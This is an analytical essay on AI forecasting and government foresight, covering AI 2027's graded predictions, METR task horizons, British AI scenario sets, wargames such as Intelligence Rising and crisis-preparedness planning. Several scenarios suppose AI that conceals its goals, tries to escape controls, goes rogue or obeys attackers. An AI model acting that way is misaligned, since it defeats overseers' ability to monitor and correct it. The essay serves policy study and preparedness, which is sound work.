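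*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025, made many specific predictions. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events predicted for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and happen in December 2027. The end of the scenario's takeoff would move to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

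The 65% depends on how the group weighted its predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop them from dominating. If it had taken the median of the individual predictions, the pace would have been 84% and the takeoff would end about a year earlier. The group also found an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. Progress in the length of coding tasks was at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace its model had predicted. AI sped up research at the companies less than the group expected, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

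The group deserves credit for publishing checkable predictions and admitting the error, though outsiders might have graded its predictions differently. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's own estimate for AGI had moved from about 2027 to about 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reported that its forecast dates had become slightly earlier again.

The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. How good that record is depends on how bold the predictions were, which is hard to judge because they came without stated probabilities. *Situational Awareness*, an influential essay from 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one reader judged three of the essay's eight main predictions on track and the other four open or too early to grade,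 with one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

### Measuring progress when the tests run out

The trend that forecasters cite most often is METR's task horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve to the system's success rate. A simple form of the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

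where $t$ is the time a person needs and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the system succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% horizon. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the system works for five hours, since it may finish much sooner than a person would.

In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. This was above the trend since 2019, in which that task length doubled every seven months. In May 2026 METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, and it warned that its current tasks couldn't give reliable values beyond 16 hours. Few of those tasks take people that long, and METR needs many failed tasks to find where success falls to 50%. One or two extra successes could therefore change the estimate by many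 hours.

Mythos's horizon for 80% success was much shorter, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is still within METR's range. This result was an early test of the forecast by the institute's panel. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, in effect a continuation of the old trend. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. METR published the Mythos result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and the best horizon was already 90% of the median forecast.

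The experts also gave a 50% chance that the horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' 2030 forecast therefore allows for a large slowdown in progress, although their forecast for the rest of 2026 allowed for none.

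AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks has changed even faster, falling from eight months to 4.7. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Newer models have since beaten both trends, which could mean that progress sped up again or that one unusually good generation of models arrived early. There are too few new models to tell which, and AISI's next estimate could easily be wrong in the other direction. A government that plans around one doubling time should know how much the estimate changed in its last revision.

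### Fast and slow views

People who expect AGI by about 2030 usually think that current methods will produce it with more computing power and modest improvements. Model performance has improved quite predictably as developers added computation and data, and systems that can do some AI research could speed up further progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Forecasters in the tournament greatly underestimated AI progress, which gives this view some support. But people who expected fast progress were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected slower progress, and test scores may overstate ability if the test questions were in the training data.

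Some people who expect AGI later think that current methods lack something essential. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argues that language models can't plan or understand the physical world well enough, and that human-level AI will require a different design. Developers may also run out of good public text to train on between 2026 and 2032. But critics have underestimated language models before. The best evidence that AGI will come later would be a much larger training run that raised test scores but produced systems that still failed at unfamiliar problems.

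Others accept that capabilities may advance quickly but expect society to change slowly. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, partly because they had to reorganise around it. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the result is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask users how much AI helps them.

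A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A minister responsible for cyber defence should pay more attention to the first, because attackers can misuse a capability long before most businesses have adopted it. Evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI matters more than the date of AGI to a minister planning unemployment benefits.

### Forecasts over decades

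Researchers have scored very few forecasts that look decades ahead. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored one set in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and accuracy fell faster with time for the border forecasts.

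This is some evidence that experts can know something useful about the distant future. But the researchers chose subjects that change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast. Few states try to build nuclear weapons, and the attempt usually takes many years. AI, by contrast, has changed greatly within three years, and there are no past arrivals of AGI from which to estimate a base rate.

Accuracy on short-range questions may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100. The most and least accurate participants held similar mixes of optimistic and pessimistic views. A correlation may appear when more questions resolve in 2030.

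Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither changed its mind much. They may have started from different beliefs about how the world works that no argument or short-term result could test.

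Long-range forecasts can also change what they predict, as Moore's law did. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The industry then planned its research around the trend, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon might attract money and talent that bring it sooner, or it might frighten governments into rules that delay it.

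Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A prime minister who hears that there is a 10% chance of a blackout can't work out from that what spending £2 billion on the grid would achieve. Two forecasts would be more useful, perhaps 10% if she does nothing and 3% if she strengthens the grid. If a blackout would cause a £50 billion loss, the reduction of seven percentage points is worth £3.5 billion, which justifies the spending. If the second forecast were 7%, the reduction would be worth only £1.5 billion, and she should look for a better plan. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because she can't both strengthen the grid and leave it alone.

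## How governments build and use AI scenarios

The prime minister could also plan for AI by testing her plans against scenarios, without asking anyone how likely a blackout is. The British government has produced two sets of AI scenarios, in 2023 and 2026. It published its methods both times, which makes it easier to see how much the scenarios depended on judgement.

### How 32 futures became five

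The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how officials and more than 70 experts built the first set. They listed 27 important questions that nobody could answer with confidence, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one they wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome is AI that only answers requests under human supervision, and the high outcome is an early form of AGI that can set its own goals. The five pairs of outcomes give $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

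The office reduced these partly through morphological analysis, which means comparing each outcome of one uncertainty with each outcome of the others and discarding any combination that contains an impossible pair. It doesn't name the pairs it ruled out in 2023, but its 2026 work contains an example. Very high job losses from AI can't easily coexist with very low adoption, because employers can't replace large numbers of workers with systems they barely use. This is still a judgement, because a few very large employers could adopt AI heavily while everyone else ignored it, and the office accepts that uneven adoption might displace many people.

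After these checks, 13 of the 32 combinations remained. A few debatable judgements about which outcomes can occur together can remove more than half of the possible futures. For example, if no two neighbouring uncertainties in the list could both be at their upper extreme, that would rule out only four pairs but leave exactly 13 combinations.

The experts then voted to help choose five scenarios that were diverse and interesting, rather than the five most likely. Some of the chosen scenarios conflict with what the experts expected. They thought that high capability and poor international cooperation would both tend to make AI less safe, but in AI Disrupts the Workforce, one of the five, capability is high, cooperation is at its minimum and safety is at its maximum.

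### The 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios on 15 June 2026, working with AISI and the science department. According to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), reviewers had pointed out that the old set mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs, so the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty. It also scored every uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations.

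Morphological analysis is much more useful at this scale, because checking 375 pairs of scores would cover all 15,625 combinations. Ruling out the pairing of the highest job losses with the lowest adoption would remove 625 combinations at once. Four of the office's five new scenarios are rewritten versions of old ones, and it added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and benefits.

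| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and organisations limit what they let AI do | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap open models spread and attackers outpace defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people keep overseeing it and unemployment stays stable | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
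| Transformation Economy | Similar AI pushes unemployment to recession levels, and most profits go abroad | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and conceals its own goals | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even in the two scenarios that score only 1 for capability, AI writes nearly all software and can do many routine digital tasks as well as a person. The scores are also approximate. Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in its main description but a 2 in the annex that compares it with the 2023 version.

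### Testing a law against five futures

Suppose officials want a law that requires AI developers to tell a regulator within three days if one of their systems causes serious harm in Britain. To stress-test it, they would ask how it would work in each scenario and what they would need to change. The office doesn't work through this example, and another official might fill in some of the boxes differently.

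| Scenario | Where the law helps | Where it fails | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The regulator hears about AI agents that delete files or obey an attacker, and has time to study each case | Serious incidents are rare, so companies may call the law red tape | Very little |
| Open Frontier | Reports reveal attacks and service failures that cross several industries | Anyone can modify an open model, and its original developer may be in China and know nothing about the incident | Make organisations that use AI report too, and hire staff to sort the reports |
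| Augmented Growth | Reports help allied countries improve their shared safety standards | Some countries may hide their own incidents | Use the same definitions and forms as allies |
| Transformation Economy | Two companies supply most of the AI, so the regulator knows whom to ask | Both are American, Britain has little leverage over them, and mass unemployment isn't an "incident" | Make reporting a condition of public contracts, and deal with unemployment separately |
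| Take-Off | A report that a system tried to escape its controls could be an early warning | The system hides its aims, and the most advanced models run in America for months before Britain gets access | Cover near misses and models in internal use, protect whistleblowers, and add outside testing |

The draft law works reasonably well in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, and is of limited use in Transformation Economy. It works badly in Open Frontier because it depends on developers knowing what happens to their models. An official thinking only of today's large American companies could easily miss this problem. In Take-Off, the law might even do harm. Incidents look isolated and the developer's fixes appear to work, so a file of resolved cases would reassure the regulator when it should be worried.

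Extending the law to organisations that use AI would help in several of these futures, so it is a sensible change to consider first. The office recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to what they would have to do now. They can also test a plan against a sudden shock, such as discovering that systems which passed every agreed safety check were dangerous.

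### Why there are no probabilities

The office says that estimating each scenario's likelihood was outside the scope of its work. It argues that people can't remove uncertainty by calculating probabilities when they don't know the range of possible outcomes. This is close to what Dror called primary uncertainty. There is also a practical reason to leave the numbers out. If officials read that one scenario had a 40% chance and the others 15% each, many would plan for the first and skim the rest.

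A detailed scenario is also very unlikely to come true exactly as written. Even if each of the six scores independently had a 50% chance of being right, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that all six were. It makes more sense to estimate the likelihood of a broad group of futures, such as all those in which progress slows.

But officials have limited budgets, and without probabilities they can't tell which improvements are worth paying for. Suppose the staff needed to handle reports from thousands of small businesses would cost £20 million a year, and would prevent £200 million of harm a year in a future like Open Frontier but none in any other. Hiring them is worthwhile if the chance of such a future is above 10%. An official who assumes that each of the five scenarios has a 20% chance would hire them, and one who thinks the chance is 5% wouldn't. The scenarios can't show which official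 is right, and the 20% has no basis because nobody chose the five to be equally likely.

The office does give some indication of likelihood. One of its main findings is that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until about 2030. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the office presumably considers this scenario less likely than some of the others. Saying so plainly would be more helpful. The 2026 set already groups its scenarios into three paths, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. Forecasters could assign probabilities to those paths, and officials could still test their plans against all five scenarios.

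In other foresight methods, participants judge likelihood directly. Organisers use a policy Delphi to learn where experts disagree about policy, and don't need a single estimate. Ojanen and colleagues used this method to study European AI governance. Their panel of policymakers, researchers and people from non-governmental organisations agreed that enforcement was important. The experts considered some policies desirable, such as giving citizens more say over AI, but thought them less probable and less feasible.

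Officials can learn from that gap which good ideas experts expect to fail without extra effort, which they can't learn from the British scenarios. However, the panel had hardly anyone from industry, so it may have misjudged what companies would accept. Nobody has yet checked whether its pessimism about citizens' involvement was right.

### Why the British government does nothing in them

In both sets, the office assumed that the British government would introduce no new policies to shape AI before 2030. This gives officials a rough baseline for comparing policies. For example, if a scenario already included a law on reporting incidents, they couldn't use it to see what difference the law would make.

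Because the scenarios leave out government responses, they become less realistic the further they run. In Transformation Economy, half the workers who lose their jobs to AI can't find new ones and AI has become the decisive political issue, yet the government still hasn't responded. The Government Office for Science itself called it implausible that Britain would do nothing, so the scenario is best read as a description of the pressure on ministers, not as a forecast of where the country would end up.

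The office also seems to break its own rule in Augmented Growth, a scenario in which allies including the Five Eyes countries agree on international safety standards. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, along with America, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so it must have taken part in some way. An official using this scenario to test a British proposal for shared standards would be testing it in a world where allies had already agreed on them.

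The assumption made the 2023 set gloomier too. Most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action, which the office had excluded, so it left out every largely favourable scenario. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses in a plan, but a minister who read all five scenarios could conclude that experts expected AI to go badly whatever she did.

### How the 2023 set has aged

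Sources give different dates for the first scenarios, probably because they became public in outline in 2023 and the full report followed in 2025. The Government Office for Science prepared them for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the government included short versions in the papers it released for the summit that October. The full report is dated January 2024, but its web page shows an update on 28 April 2025, and the office now gives April 2025 as the publication date. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* says the government published them in 2023.

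This matters because the content is from 2023 whichever date a reader sees. The report treats GPT-4 as one of the most advanced models, and gives a list of "turning points in 2025" that might lead to each scenario. By the official date of publication, nearly four months of 2025 had already passed. Some of those turning points can now be compared with what happened:

| Turning point imagined for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
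|---|---|---|
| Conflict cuts the supply of advanced chips, and open-source developers learn to manage with less computing power | Unpredictable Advanced AI | No war cut off the supply, but China's DeepSeek released a strong open model after training it at a fraction of its Western rivals' costs |
| A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrower systems | AI Disrupts the Workforce | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and leading developers kept building general systems |
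| Criminals get easy tools for phishing, based on open models | AI "Wild West" | This happened, but one such tool, WormGPT, was already on sale in mid-2023 |
| Authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI around the world | AI "Wild West" | Chinese developers became the leaders in open models |
| A new design for AI systems ends doubts about further progress | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Partly: developers made large gains by training models to reason before answering, but without abandoning the existing design |
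| An AI-driven medical breakthrough wins over the public | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | AI helped medical research, but public opinion remained mixed |

The five scenarios are better judged by whether they covered a wide enough range of futures than by how many of their details came true. Counting those details would be unfair, because they weren't predictions and they belong to different futures that couldn't all happen. The office expected the real future to contain elements of all five scenarios, but almost any future would, so this claim can hardly turn out to be wrong.

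AI passed the lower end of the office's range for 2030 about four years early. Its most pessimistic scenario about progress, AI Disappoints, described AI in 2030 as still struggling with complex reasoning and usually needing close human supervision. By February 2026, METR put the best model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, meaning the model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. In the 2026 version, the office wrote that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and gave the scenario a milder name.

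The upper end has also moved. In 2023 the office treated runaway self-improvement as a "wildcard", a possible but unlikely development by 2030 that officials might use as a shock. Most of that wildcard is now in Take-Off, one of the five main scenarios, in which automated AI research sets off rapid recursive improvement from 2029. The office also cut the safety score of Take-Off's closest predecessor from 4 to 1.

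Officials can't compare scores between the two sets because both ends of the range have shifted. A capability score of 1 meant a supervised chatbot in 2023 and means a highly skilled programmer in 2026. If the range shifts this much again in the next three years, a department that tests a ten-year plan against the current set will need to retest it well before the plan ends.

### Whose future it is

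Critics object that scenarios present their authors' assumptions as a neutral range of possibilities. The British sets offer some support for this objection. The office generally assumed that better AI would lead to wider use, although it admits that people might distrust very capable systems or lack access to them. A plan could therefore pass all five tests and still fail if AI became very capable but few people used it.

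The choice of experts also affects which futures seem natural. The 16 outside experts thanked in the office's 2026 report come mostly from universities and research institutes, with a few from companies such as Google DeepMind and IBM. None is listed as representing a trade union or consumer group, though job losses are one of the six uncertainties. Cremer and Kemp made a similar criticism of research on threats to humanity's survival. The office did commission a small study of members of the public in 2023. Participants put safety ahead of AI's capabilities and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

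The office hopes that departments will use its scenarios as a shared baseline. That would make it easier for the treasury and the health department to compare plans, but both plans would share any blind spots in the scenarios. The transport workshops also showed that people can start to favour whatever looked useful in the scenario they were given.

Officials who plan without scenarios also make assumptions, and usually don't write them down. The office published its scores and explained how it thinks each uncertainty affects the others, so anyone who disagrees can change a score and see what follows. Departments can make such changes too, though they may introduce problems of their own. When the health department adapted the 2026 framework, it assumed advanced AI would exist and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It reasoned that the important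 question for health was how Britain would use such AI, not whether it would exist. That is probably the right choice for a study of AI's effects on health care. But a hospital plan that depends on AI doing most of the paperwork should be tested against Slow Burn, one of the scenarios the department dropped.

Other critics think talk of powerful future AI takes attention away from people AI is already harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were doing at the time, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data and filling the internet with synthetic media.

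Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in America and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

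This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one kind of risk uses up people's capacity to worry about another. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a survey participant can be concerned about every risk at once, while an official who spends a month on Take-Off can't spend it on biased hiring software. The British scenario sets show a small sign of attention shifting away from bias. In 2023 the office listed potential bias as part of the safety uncertainty and named reducing it as one of three actions that would help in any future. In 2026, bias is absent from both the list of uncertainties and the key findings. The 2026 set still covers other present harms, including fraud, fake media and harm from AI companions. Other parts of government may be dealing with bias, but the critics would be right to ask which ones.

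### Whether any department decided differently

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to test policies and that it is in regular demand. Thirteen government bodies, including the treasury and the defence ministry, took part in workshops for the second. The office doesn't name a policy that any department adopted, dropped or rewrote because of either set.

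The most detailed account of anyone using the scenarios comes from the health department's project. Staff extended three scenarios further into the future, interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them, and used their analysis of the transcripts to improve the scenarios. The project's stated purpose was to test the department's current strategies. It may well have helped the department to think, but the published account does not report any changes to those strategies.

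Decisions may have changed without anyone announcing it, since departments rarely explain in public why they abandoned a draft. This would be easy to check in future. Each department could write down what it intends to do, how much it will spend and how confident it is before a workshop and again a month later, much as the transport experts did with their opinions. The office would then at least know which plans had changed.

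## Simulated AI crises

In a simulation exercise, a participant plays the government and must decide what it does next, usually with too little time and information. The British government's AI scenarios, by contrast, leave out government action so that officials can see what would happen without it.

### How an exercise runs

Suppose a prime minister wants to rehearse the response to a blackout caused by an AI-assisted attack. The organisers assign eight roles, including the prime minister, the energy minister, the grid operator and the head of the company whose AI model the attackers used. Each player also gets a private briefing. Only the company head knows that her staff noticed suspicious use of the model two weeks ago, and only the energy minister knows that backup generators have failed at three hospitals.

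The exercise proceeds in turns, and the first might cover the first hour of the blackout. The players have limited resources, such as enough engineers to restore power to two of four regions. They choose their actions, then the organisers decide the results and introduce a new event, perhaps a newspaper report that blames the wrong country. After four or five turns, the organisers stop the game and reveal the private briefings. In the review, the players might discover that nobody asked the company head what she knew, because each thought somebody else would.

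*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes of exercise. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players say how they would respond to a situation and explain why, but their answers don't usually change what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, players' decisions affect how the scenario develops. A full-scale wargame produces the most detail, but it can take a year to prepare and last more than a week, which is longer than most ministers can spare.

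### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build extremely powerful AI. In the standard version, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team can take two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree". The top level of the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

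The teams commit to their moves without seeing one another's, and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and soft power, often with a roll of the dice. If the American government tries to nationalise Microsoft, for example, the facilitator may require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. A team that deploys the most powerful AI must roll to determine whether it is safe.

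Three of the game's designers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Another 22 were for students, trainees or academics, seven for think tanks and non-profits, four for AI companies, two for insurers and three for other groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't list government departments as a category, so probably few of the people playing presidents and ministers had worked for one.

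The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the games. They later pooled their recollections and agreed on 12 recurring patterns. They mostly say that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games", so readers can't work out percentages. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do name the rules connected with most of the patterns, which helps in judging how far the game itself produced them:

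| What the facilitators saw | What in the game encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Governments reacted late, and global stability fell | Companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and new AI products create problems that reduce stability |
| Parties often broke agreements to slow down or work together | The facilitator can privately ask each party whether it will cheat |
| American elections disrupted long-term plans | The facilitator rolls dice for an election every two turns |
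| The side that was losing the race attacked the leader | Teams have victory conditions, and can use military and cyber power |
| Companies neglected safety until the end | Safety research uses effort that could go towards winning |
| Teams stole one another's AI research | Teams can build up cyber power and act in secret |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments were proactive, so the fact that companies usually did is weak evidence about real governments. It is more interesting that the players mostly didn't act early, although they could have and many of them knew about AI risk. Even when companies were close to automating large numbers of jobs, some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules.

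The players also had to invent their own policies, and the facilitators thought they often struggled to come up with good ones. Real ministers have departments to do this. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of the study. Comparing the two versions would be useful. If governments acted sooner with the policy tree, some of their slowness without it was probably due to players running out of ideas.

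The result about agreements is also hard to interpret. Only a few games had an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most powerful AI, and in most of those at least one party tried to cheat. Asking players in private whether they want to cheat may well give them the idea. Agreements can also fail often even if most parties are honest, because one party can break them. The facilitator made cheating harder when the parties had put more effort into checking on one another, which seems realistic.

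Players' expectations probably mattered most in the elections. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and tended to end badly for the world. They also found that even American players weren't good at switching between playing a president of one party and one of the other. The pattern may therefore reflect the players' views of Republicans. China looked more consistent and responsible, but the Chinese team had no elections, and none of the games took place in China, though eight were fully online.

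In the formal race model, a team that was behind could catch up only by taking fewer precautions. In the game, it could also attack. Teams that were behind did so in quite a few games, which made the facilitators more worried about an AI race leading to war. In almost every game, the facilitators also explicitly let teams delay deploying the most powerful AI, but no team did so because of immediate safety concerns. Many players knew the risks, so ignorance can't easily explain this. But a team has little to gain from waiting when the game is about to end, whereas a real company could launch its product a few months later.

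The designers had made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly to surprise players, and were dismayed when the faster pace proved more accurate. They also underestimated start-ups, which had only a minor role beside large companies in the game but went on to produce many of the best systems.

Early versions of the game also included teams that had no advanced AI research and no direct authority over it. These teams had few options and hardly affected the outcome. That may be realistic, but it makes the game less useful to a country like Canada that wants to know what it could do.

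### The Canadian exercise

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss how AI could threaten national security by 2030. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. The event was more like a structured discussion of scenarios than a game such as Intelligence Rising.

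In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible futures, then chose five. In AI Stall, AI barely improves but spreads widely, including to criminals. In Precarious Precipice, AI can do tasks that take experts hours or days, and may be one breakthrough away from AGI. The other three involve superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In Hypercompetition, rival companies or states control it and might go to war. In Hyperpower, one company or state controls it and might rule as a tyrant, and in Rogue ASI, nobody controls it.

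The main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of these futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. But the hosts had deliberately chosen extreme scenarios that governments neglect, so a day spent discussing them was likely to end with a call to prepare for them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also make a good argument that doesn't depend on the workshop, which is that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to have plans.

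Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend "no regrets" measures that would help in most futures, such as monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and agreeing emergency procedures with other countries. They also list "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario. Governments would normally prepare these bets and wait, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to carry out both kinds of measure as soon as possible.

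That would be difficult, because some of the bets conflict. For AI Stall, they recommend removing regulations that slow AI adoption, but for Precarious Precipice, they recommend international limits, if necessary, on how much of society countries automate. A government could promote reliable AI in offices while limiting it in power stations, but it couldn't fully pursue both policies. An exercise could usefully make officials choose between them with a fixed budget.

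Governments have published little about exercises on AI crises, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that much of what wargamers know stays inside military universities and think tanks. More has been published on how governments should prepare. In 2025, RAND outlined how a government could plan for losing control of an AI system, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published proposals on AI security incidents. These plans don't show how officials would perform in a crisis.

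### Planning by capability

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, criticise such work for examining one kind of crisis in depth and ignoring the rest. They propose a method defence planners already use. Officials list the functions the state would need in many different crises, rather than predicting which crisis will happen. They then compare those functions with what the state has and fill the most important gaps.

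They began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, the use of AI to seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. They did this to keep one familiar threat from dominating the list. When the American government drew up a similar list in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

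Each function combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "AI models". For every scenario, raters ask whether the function would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score separately how well it would work and how much harm it would do, because a measure can be both very effective and very damaging.

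Take the power to order the shutdown of a compromised AI service. Suppose attackers have taken over an AI service that thousands of organisations use, and are breaking into 20 of those organisations every hour. The table compares a government that has to improvise with one that has prepared. The times are invented:

| Step | Improvised | Prepared | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the attack | 3 hours | 2 hours | Information: a contact at the company who answers at night |
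| Decide who is in charge | 3 hours | None | Authority: a lead department, named in advance |
| Find a legal power and write the order | 5 hours | 1 hour | Authority: a suitable law and a draft order |
| Warn hospitals and other critical users | 4 hours | 2 hours | Information: a current list of who depends on the service |
| Shut the service down and check that it is off | 3 hours | 1 hour | Staff: engineers who have practised |
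| Total | 18 hours | 6 hours | |

The attackers would break into 360 organisations in the first case and 120 in the second. Naming a lead department saves three hours and costs almost nothing, while the legal power saves four hours but may require a new law. But if hospitals rely on the service to manage prescriptions, shutting it down before they can switch to paper might do more harm than the attack.

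Mengesha and colleagues work out when to act by going through a scenario step by step, asking at each point whether action is needed yet, whether a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and whether the action could still reach its target. If the attackers have copied the AI model to computers abroad, a British order may no longer reach it. Officials would then need another government's help, so the list of functions should include getting that help quickly.

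Britain could add such a list to its National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 kinds of emergency response in 2026. But the government's risk register treats AI as a long-term problem rather than a possible sudden emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues found that no named body is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. They suggest that governments start by choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking their contacts with AI companies and allies. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid pandemic, although having them beforehand would have been more useful.

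In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of the 65 functions on their list and judged that governments would generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If each of 12 essential functions had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%.

Getting institutions to work together ranked near the top under most of the rules tested for choosing priorities. But it was judged able to decisively change the outcome without doing severe harm in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. A government that took only the cheap first steps might therefore be well organised but unable to stop the crisis.

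These figures are very preliminary. The team rated each function no more than twice, without a panel of outside experts. A complete version would cover about 1,800 pairs of functions and scenarios, with up to five judgements for each. The method also still relies partly on prediction, because a function looks more valuable if the chosen scenarios need it, even if those scenarios are all very unlikely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they haven't worked out when a government should start paying for each function.

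### What an exercise can find

A list of functions shows officials what to test, and an exercise can show whether those functions are in place. A single exercise can reveal that the energy minister and the head of the cyber agency each think the other can order the shutdown. It might also reveal that two departments plan to use the same 40 engineers, or that the emergency number for an AI company reaches its sales office. These problems exist even if the simulated blackout is unlikely to happen, and officials can fix them the following week.

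Exercises can't show how likely a simulated crisis, such as a blackout, is to happen. If 15 of 43 games had ended in war, a statistician could estimate that similar players would start a war in about 35% of games, give or take 14 percentage points. Running another 400 games would make that estimate more precise but would reveal almost nothing about the chance of a real war, which doesn't depend on the game's rules or who signed up to play.

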